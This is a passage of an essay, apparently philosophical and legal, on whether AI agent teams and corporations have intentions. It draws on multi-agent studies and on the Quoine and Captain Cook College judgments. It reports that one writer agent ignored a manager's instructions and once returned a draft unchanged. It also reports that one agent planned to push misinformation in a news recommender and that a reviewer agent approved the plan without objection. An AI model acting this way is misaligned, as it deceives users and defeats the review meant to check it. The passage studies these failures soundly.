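Code gave the manager part of its power. When the manager sent a draft back, LangGraph ran the writer again, and the writer could not skip its turn. Code also limited the manager by blocking its request for a third revision in three runs. But the code did not control what the writer did with its extra turn. The writer faced no penalty for ignoring the manager's instructions, and once it returned the draft unchanged.

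Five language models graded the reports from 1 to 5. Teams without binding authority scored higher on utility (d = 0.42) and clarity (d = 0.34), where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The gaps were small in absolute terms, with average utility at 4.72 without binding authority and 4.62 with it. Teams with binding authority also used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes and that developers pay for.

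The gap arose during revision. The writer's first draft, written before the manager intervened, was much like the other team's report. Second drafts contained more hedges, such as "may" and "could", and the typical revision kept 88% of the previous draft. The writer seems to have responded to criticism by softening its claims instead of reconsidering them. Some of those claims may have deserved softening, but we can't tell which by counting hedges.

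The quality scores are weaker evidence than the drafts. The result for clarity depends on which models do the grading. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. They chose the report from the team without binding authority in 21 of 39 cases, hardly better than chance, and they often disagreed with each other.

The study also doesn't separate the effect of being obliged to revise from the effect of revising. When the manager could only comment, the writer never got another turn, so it couldn't choose to follow the advice. A cleaner test would give the writer a second turn in both conditions and tell it in only one of them that the manager's instructions were binding.

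This manager's refusals had more effect than those of many AI managers, since each one led to another round of work. In 13 runs it also ended the work without the critic's approval, so the manager alone decided that the report would be the team's answer. But an approver's decisions should guide what the organization does next, and this manager's decisions affected the order of the steps much more than the content of the report. After a refusal, the manager could expect another draft, but it would probably be the previous one with more qualifications.

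If the team intended to write a useful report, we would expect its revisions to make the report more useful. They apparently didn't, but this is only weak evidence against that intention. Human committees also edit reports until they are vague, and nobody concludes that the committees never meant to write good ones. Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager send work back only when a check has failed, for example because a section is missing. The worker then learns what to fix, not just that its boss is dissatisfied.

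### A guide for the whole procedure

In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested a structure that gives agents this kind of specific correction. Their agents served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Each company had a written policy. An agent at the phone company, for instance, had to diagnose a fault before telling the customer how to fix it, and then check that the fix had worked.

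The system turns the policy into a graph of steps. Before the agent answers a customer, a second language model identifies which required step is still missing and instructs the agent to do it. It treats a customer's eligibility as established only if a tool has confirmed it, however sympathetic the customer's story. Ordinary code tracks each request's progress.

With the policy only in its prompt, an agent running on GPT 5.4 handled 42% of tasks correctly on all four attempts, averaged over the three companies. With the guide, it handled 62%. The shop's figure barely changed, while the phone company's rose from 19% to 61%. Kang and colleagues also checked whether the phone company's agent followed the required steps in order. It did so and solved the problem in 17.5% of runs without the guide and 56.2% with it.

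They then removed parts of the system, using a smaller set of 40 phone company tasks:

| What the agent had | Tasks correct on all four attempts |
|---|---|
| The policy text in its prompt | 25.0% |
| The policy text and the graph in its prompt | 32.5% |
| A second model that guided it from the policy text | 35.0% |
| A second model that guided it from the graph | 67.5% |

A better-organized rule in the prompt therefore helped only a little. At the shop, giving the agent the graph to follow on its own lowered its score from 57.5% to 35%.

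The guide corrects the agent but cannot force it to comply. If the agent tries to change a customer's account too early, code blocks the first attempt and the second model explains what is missing. An agent that ignored this explanation and immediately tried again would succeed.

Kang and colleagues prove that whether a stricter gate solves the problem depends on where the gate is. They define a first deviation as a step after which the agent can no longer complete a procedure correctly, though it could before. Even a checker that makes no mistakes and can block any step it inspects will keep the procedure valid in every case if and only if it inspects every possible first deviation before it happens. A gate that checks only account changes can't stop the agent from telling a customer to reset her phone before diagnosing the fault. The $500 gate in the purchasing team has the same limit,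 because it can't make the purchasing agent compare prices before asking for approval.

The guide does some of what Bratman expects of an intention. Its record of completed steps lasts from one message to the next and affects what the agent does later, and the system returns to missed steps. But the steps come from a policy the researchers supplied, and the aim of each conversation comes from the customer. A car's navigation system also tracks the driver's position and brings her back after a wrong turn, but the driver chooses the destination. To show that the agent and its guide had an intention of their own, we would need to find something they had settled on together.

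### Requirements that disappear when agents divide the work

A structure can hold agents only to the requirements it contains. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied requests that pass through several agents. An orchestrator reads the user's request, two workers each propose part of a decision, and another agent merges the parts. For example, a request might require two departments to stay under a combined spending limit, which neither worker can ensure alone.

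The orchestrator passed on the requirements in ordinary prose in some runs and in a structured format in others. In a third version, it listed each requirement as an exact quotation, with a condition that a program could test. Code then signed the list, so that any later change would be detectable, and tested the final decision against it.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small model. When nobody interfered with the messages, the system's decision violated a requirement in 62.5% of runs with prose and 56.2% with the structured format. With the tested list this fell to 14.6%, whether or not code had signed the list. When the researchers supplied a correct list, there were no violations. The remaining errors therefore came from the orchestrator, which had captured only about 85% of the requirements. A signature can show that the list hasn't changed since the orchestrator wrote it, but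 not that the orchestrator understood the request.

The signed list also made the system safer mainly by causing it to reach no decision, which happened in about 40% of runs. The system made no more correct decisions with the list than with the structured format. With two other models, the signed list led to slightly more violations than the structured format, though Chen and colleagues did not test whether those differences could be due to chance.

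A missing requirement does not by itself count against an intention. A shopper who mishears "two pints of milk" as "ten" still intends to buy ten pints. But the program would have enforced a list of random conditions just as reliably. Its reliability shows that the decision depended on the list, but not that the organization was aiming at anything on it.

Shen and colleagues found a related loss when they compared AI organizations with single agents that used the same model. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, completed them without considering the ethics. A single agent, which was given the whole problem, always discussed the ethics.

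Reviewers did not make up for this. One software team had to build a news recommender from a collection of articles that included fake ones. An agent devised a strategy to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. In the terms used for Citibank, the approval was valid, although the approver had the facts it needed to refuse.

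The gap depended on the model and the task. With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy scored 0.48 lower than a single agent on an ethics scale from 0 to 1, but with the later Opus 4.5 it scored only 0.05 lower. In a task about treating sepsis, the gap shrank from 0.15 to 0.01. In the news task, it stayed at 0.14. The researchers found no consistent gap with OpenAI's GPT models.

Where the gap exists, it helps French's side of the argument. The same model, Opus 4.1, behaved differently in an organization than alone, and the organization was also better at the business goals. This fits badly with Velasquez's view that an organization only carries out what its members intend, since the members often refused the work on their own. But the ethical limits mostly disappeared because no agent passed them on, and there is no sign that any agent, or the organization as a whole, decided to drop them. In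 much the same way, drivers who each brake a little can cause a traffic jam that nobody intended, even though it is a product of how the traffic is organized.

### Whether reliability can amount to intention

Someone who doubts that AI organizations have intentions can accept all of these results. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar doubt about single models. It discusses a theory that a model's words are about things in the world because the model produces them using internal states that correspond to those things. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't follow that the model does this intentionally. The paper concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

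A functionalist thinks that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in an agent's conduct, and can answer roughly like this:

1. An intention is a state that settles what to do and keeps later conduct on course.
2. If an organization keeps to a course while its members and circumstances change, some state of the organization is playing that role.
3. So the organization has an intention, whatever it is made of.

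As it stands, the argument would also imply that the vending machine has an intention. The functionalist therefore has to add Pettit's requirement that agents be flexible. An agent with an intention can reach the same end by different means, and it stops trying if there is no longer any point.

Suppose the photograph company's purchasing team has approved the $800 backup drive. If the team intended to buy the drive to protect the photographs, it would look for another seller if the first ran out of stock, refuse if another agent asked for the same $800 to buy a coffee machine, and cancel the order if the company moved all its photographs to another firm's servers. A payment formula that only compares prices with the budget would do none of these things. No study described here made changes like these after a team had settled on a plan of its own, so the results are not enough to attribute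 intentions to the teams, even by the functionalist's standard.

An intention doesn't require perfect reliability, however. The guided agent at the phone company failed at least once on 39% of its tasks, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a vending machine. The agent is still closer to having an intention than the machine is, because it can deal with an unfamiliar fault and then return to the procedure.

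If a team did pass such tests, the functionalist would say that nothing was missing. List and Pettit's conditions for group agency apply to the group, and as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, a group can meet them even if its members have no beliefs or desires in common. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes a similar claim about AI, arguing that a system can be highly capable of acting toward goals even if some of its components are not, provided those components can use tools, keep a memory and interact. In the phone company results, the ability to complete a procedure likewise came from a combination, since the graph and the second model each helped only a little alone but together more than doubled the agent's success.

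*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a way to measure how far a team acts as one unit rather than a loose collection of agents. It uses information theory to look for synergy, which is roughly information that the agents carry jointly but none carries alone. This would be useful further evidence, but it couldn't replace the tests with the backup drive. Two firms that had divided a market might also be closely coordinated, and we would still want to know what goal, if any, their coordination served.

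Hard-coded rules raise a further doubt about reliability. If a gate stops every purchase above $500 that lacks approval, we can't tell from the team's perfect record whether the purchasing agent would have overspent without the gate. The functionalist can reply that the question is about the organization, which includes the gate. A woman who has some of her salary paid into an account that she can't touch until she retires still intends to save, even if she would spend the money given the chance. That seems right, but she chose the account. An outside developer may have installed the gate without anyone in the organization choosing it or being able to change it. The gate then still controls the organization's spending, but it is harder to see it as the organization's way of carrying out its own plan.

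The undermining thesis also requires that drifting from an intention count as a mistake. Functionalists can treat this as one more role to fill. A system that notices a missed step, states what is missing and goes back to it does at least part of what people do when they treat something as a mistake. But a thermostat also corrects deviations, so correction can't be enough. The functionalist would probably add that the team must be able to revise its plan for reasons. Hart's followers would also want somebody to accept the plan as a standard, as they would with an approver's role. Experiments on reliability can't settle whether that acceptance is necessary.

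## Two court judgments on the mental states of systems run by rules

Courts sometimes have to decide what an organization knew or intended, whether or not philosophers agree on what that requires. In Singapore in 2020, judges had to decide what a trading company knew when its program made 13 trades in the middle of the night. In Australia in 2024, judges had to assess the state of mind of a college that had removed checks from its enrolment process. The trading company's rules ran as code, while the college relied on people who could have acted differently.

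### Thirteen trades at midnight

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. To keep the market going, it also placed its own offers to buy and sell, at prices that one of its programs took from other exchanges. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April 2017 and forgot to update that program, which stopped placing new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. The remaining offers dwindled over the next six days.

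B2C2, another trading company, used a program written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The program calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Boonen foresaw that there might sometimes be too few offers, and the program needed a starting price to run, so he set a fixed "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for one ether as a fallback. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

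Around midnight on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the going rate, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms said a filled order was irreversible.

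### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was that its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side actually knew it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. The judges therefore had to ask what B2C2 knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the morning.

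Four of the five judges, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, reasoned that the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and that it lacked "the capacity to develop its own responses to varying conditions". Its actions resulted from how Boonen had written it, so they used his knowledge to determine what B2C2 knew. They asked whether he had set the deep price when he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

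The legal scholars Low and Mik had objected that this approach expects a programmer to know about future mistakes "a la Nostradamus". The majority replied that he need only have foreseen the type of mistake. They also took into account anything he learned before the contract was made. If Boonen had heard on 15 April that Quoine's program had failed and left his own running to profit, this would have counted against B2C2.

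The evidence favoured Boonen. He had lowered the deep price twice, and his main concern was to keep the program running and protect the company if something unexpected happened. He thought trades at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might happen. The morning after, he sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority thought a man who had planned the windfall would not have reacted like this.

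They also rejected the defence at common law on the separate ground that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine therefore lost on the contract, but it won on whether it had held the bitcoin in trust.

As with the photograph company's payment formula, we can fairly say that B2C2 had a general intention covering these trades, though nobody there expected them. This explains why the majority found no mistake on B2C2's side, whereas Citibank's staff had misunderstood their own instruction.

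### What a reasonable trader would have known

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought it artificial to judge the trades by what Boonen had foreseen many months earlier. To win on that test, Quoine would have had to show that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades, or had known that *any* trade at the deep price would be a mistake. When people trade face to face, a court considers what they know about the market at the time. If a seller quotes a price "per pound" but means "per piece", an experienced buyer sees the error at once.

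Mance saw no reason why a company should escape this rule by trading through a computer. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. He proposed to ask what any reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. The answer was obvious, since Boonen himself had recognized a breakdown as soon as he looked.

The majority answered that both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at each deal, and could have bargained for one. Mance objected that people can nearly always include terms in their contracts to cover mistakes, and that the law of mistake exists for the cases in which they haven't.

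Mance's rule arguably gives the fairer result, but it depends on what B2C2 would have known if somebody had been awake, not on anything it knew at midnight. The majority looked for something that a person actually knew or intended, though he had last thought about it long before. Neither Mance nor the majority treated the program itself as knowing anything.

### A college that removed its checks

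Captain Cook College sold online vocational courses. The Australian government paid eligible students' fees directly to the college under a federal loan scheme, as the leading judges explain in a passage reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Unconscionability and Accountability* (2024), and the students were left with a debt. The college could therefore earn money from people who were unsuited to a course or didn't realize they had enrolled.

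The college knew about these risks and had safeguards that reduced them. It then changed its enrolment process to remove those safeguards, according to the official summary of the High Court of Australia's judgment in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a case named after the company behind the college. The ACCC, the consumer regulator that brought the case, reports in *High Court dismisses Captain Cook College's appeal against systemic unconscionable conduct finding* that the college claimed more than $50 million under the scheme.

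Australian consumer law forbids conduct in trade that is "in all the circumstances, unconscionable". Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, a law firm's note, describes this as conduct so far outside the norms of acceptable commercial behaviour that it offends conscience. All seven judges agreed that exposing the students to the risk was enough to make the college's conduct unconscionable. Another firm's note, Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, says the college could be liable even without evidence that its decision makers wanted students to be harmed.

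So the court did not have to find that the college was trying to enrol people who didn't understand what they were signing. The college foresaw the risk and went ahead, which means it exposed students to the risk intentionally in Pettit's weak sense. But the harm need not have been part of its plan. If the college planned only to collect as many fees as possible, $50 million from suitable students might have served that plan just as well.

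The court also held Blake Wills liable. He was chief operating officer of the college's parent company and, for part of the period, acting chief executive of the college. The law applies to anyone "knowingly concerned" in a company's contravention, which Ashurst explains requires awareness of the essential matters that make up the conduct. The judges therefore had to consider what Wills himself knew, but some of them approached the college's state of mind differently.

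### Bant's model of systems intentionality

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, developed a model called systems intentionality for cases in which nobody can find a single guilty individual. A short statement of it published by Starling Insights (2024) says that corporations manifest their states of mind through their actual systems of conduct, policies and practices. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

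1. A corporation has no natural mind or memory, and the people through whom it acts often change.
2. To pursue its purposes over time, it therefore needs systems of conduct, which are regular ways of doing things that outlast particular employees.
3. The relevant system is the one it actually operates, whatever its manual says.
4. A system works only if certain things are known, and it is suited to produce certain results. An outsider can therefore work out from the system what the corporation knows and what it is trying to do.
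5. A corporation that adopts such a system and keeps it has that knowledge and intention, even if no single employee does.

ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, has published an explanation comparing such a system to a recipe. Someone baking a cake from a recipe must know what flour is and how to beat eggs, and we can tell this from what she does without reading her mind. According to the explanation, the analysis stays the same if some of the steps are automated. A baker who uses an electric mixer presumably still intends to make the cake. Likewise, if the college had replaced its enrolment staff with software, a court applying the model would still look for the college's intention in the process as a whole.

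"Manifest" has two meanings here. A system can reveal a state of mind, as a burglar's purchases of gloves and a crowbar reveal his plan. On Bant's model, the system also *instantiates* the corporation's state of mind, so that having the intention consists in running the system. Lawyers who accept only the first meaning can still use the model as a guide to evidence. The second meaning involves a philosophical claim similar to French's, except that French looked at how a company reaches its decisions and Bant looks at what it routinely does.

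This gives the model an answer to Brown's objection that an institution's procedure can hide its real reasons. If an oil company says it is protecting birdlife but cuts back only where green investors are watching, its practice reveals its real reason.

However, we can't infer from someone's following a process that they know the reasons for its steps or all of its effects. A baker can follow a recipe perfectly without knowing why it calls for a spoonful of vinegar. A college that had inherited an enrolment process without any checks might run it efficiently and have no idea that some students didn't know they had enrolled. Captain Cook College would have had trouble making this excuse, because a company that has had a safeguard against unwitting enrolment presumably knows that it happens.

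Justice Gordon expressly used the model. The law firm Macpherson Kelley quotes her statement that "a corporate system can be understood as a manifestation of corporate intentionality". Justice Edelman, in separate reasons, preferred the term "systems liability" and thought that a corporation's knowledge could be implicit in its system. His approach allows a court to establish a corporate state of mind without evidence about the individuals responsible. Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported Gordon's reasoning on this point. Gordon and Edelman both cited Bant's work, according to Bant's note on the University of Western Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* page.

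The decision's reach is less certain. Two days later, Bant (2024) suggested in an email, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, that the two judges' reasoning was arguably general enough to apply across civil and criminal law. *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, goes further. It says the High Court found that corporations think through their systems, and it predicts that the decision will affect wrongdoing that involves AI. But Gordon put "think" in quotation marks, and the case was about a college's enrolment process, not AI.

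### What separates the two judgments

Code may seem to explain the difference. B2C2's program could not depart from its rules, so the judges looked to the person who wrote them. The college's process depended on people, so the judges in that case looked at the process. We can test this explanation by swapping the two set-ups.

Suppose the college had enrolled students entirely by software and had removed its safeguards by deleting a few lines of code. Students would have faced the same risk and the college would have known as much about it, so its conduct would seem no less unconscionable. Now suppose B2C2 had employed a night clerk with written instructions to quote 10 bitcoin whenever the screen was empty. A court would then have asked what the clerk realized when somebody accepted the quote. The clerk matters because she would have been there to notice the error, which would be true even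 if software had forced her to quote that price.

In both cases, people could have acted otherwise, if we look beyond the night of the trades. Boonen could have changed the deep price on any day before then, and the college could have restored its checks. But the college knew that its process could enrol unwitting people, while Boonen did not know that the exchange was failing.

The legal questions also differed. The Singapore judges had to decide whether one party knew about another's mistake when they made particular contracts, so the judges had to establish what somebody knew by then. The Australian judges had to evaluate a way of doing business, so it was natural to look at a pattern of conduct.

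Yet each approach would probably give the same result in the other case. B2C2's system was designed to keep quoting in an empty market on terms that protected B2C2. Under Bant's model, that design would show that B2C2 knew the market might empty, but not that it knew any buyer would be mistaken. If B2C2 had received ten such windfalls and kept the deep price, both approaches would support a different conclusion, the majority's because Boonen would have known by then. At the college, people such as Wills knew enough for a court to find knowledge in the ordinary way.

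The approaches give different results when knowledge is spread across several people. One college employee might know how many unwitting students the checks catch, another might remove the checks to save money without having seen those figures, and a third might notice only that revenue is rising. No individual knows that the college is profiting from people who don't know they have enrolled. English courts have traditionally had to find an individual whose knowledge counts as the company's, and a court following that approach would struggle to say that the college knew. On Bant's model, the college could still know it. The approaches would disagree in the same way whether the checks were made through phone calls or by code.

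The two judgments don't settle whether an organization really has intentions. Courts attribute knowledge and intention to companies for legal purposes, such as deciding who bears a loss or pays a penalty, and can do so without claiming to describe a mind. For example, a legislature could abolish the rule that treats people as knowing what they ought to have known, without changing what anybody knows. The judgments are still useful to philosophers for their arguments, whose quality doesn't depend on what a court decides.

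### Agents that are not deterministic

It is harder to reason from the program to the programmer, as the Singapore majority did, when the program is a language model. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers this problem for systems that can give different outputs for the same input and act without a human in the loop. The trial judge in the Quoine case had already said that the law would need to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

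Determinism is probably the wrong test, though. A developer can set a language model always to choose its most probable output, which makes it at least close to deterministic, and still not know how it will respond to an unusual offer. A program that picks one of two prices at random is not deterministic, but its programmer knows everything it might do. The majority also said that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses, which better explains why Boonen's knowledge was enough.

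Suppose a seller lists an $800 drive for $8 by mistake. The photograph company's purchasing agent writes in its log that the price must be a typing error and orders 50 of them before the seller notices. The total is $400, so the order doesn't need the manager agent's approval. Unlike the mistake in the Quoine case, this one concerns a term of the contract, the price.

If a court considered only what the staff knew when they wrote the agent's prompt, the company could probably keep its 50 drives, since the staff had never thought about misprints. But if a human clerk had written the same note, a court would probably have treated the company as knowing about the error. It would be strange if the company could improve its legal position by replacing the clerk with an agent that noticed and recorded the same error. A court could avoid this by treating the log as the company's knowledge, without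 deciding whether the agent understands anything. Mance's test would avoid it more simply, because any reasonable buyer would recognize the error, and the test does not depend on what kind of program placed the order.

Bant's model is less useful for this order, because one purchase is not a system, and works much better for tendencies. Suppose a college uses AI agents to enrol students, and in one case out of 50 they sign up somebody who hasn't understood the debt. Nobody can predict which students these will be, but there will be about 200 among 10,000 enrolments. If the college sees these figures and keeps the agents as they are, its practice includes those enrolments. The agents' prompt might tell them to enrol only people who understand the debt, but under Bant's model what counts is what the agents do.

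A hard-coded rule can make a company's state of mind easier to establish. When employees are supposed to phone every new student, the calls may gradually stop because busy staff skip them, without anybody deciding to end them. When software makes the calls, somebody has to change it to stop them, and there is often a record of who did so and when, which makes it easier to show that the company adopted the new process. It is harder to show that a company *keeps* a process in any meaningful sense if the code has been running for years and everybody has forgotten about it.

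A court would also have to decide whose state of mind the process manifests. *Rethinking Corporate Groups* applies Bant's model to groups of companies, which can operate as coordinated systems, and suggests that such a system typically manifests the parent company's state of mind. By analogy, a court would probably attribute an AI team's conduct to the company that deploys it, which the court can fine. If the agents had designed their own enrolment procedure and kept revising it to meet the same goal as circumstances changed, the steps of Bant's model would fit the team about as well as they fit the college, but the court would still fine the college.
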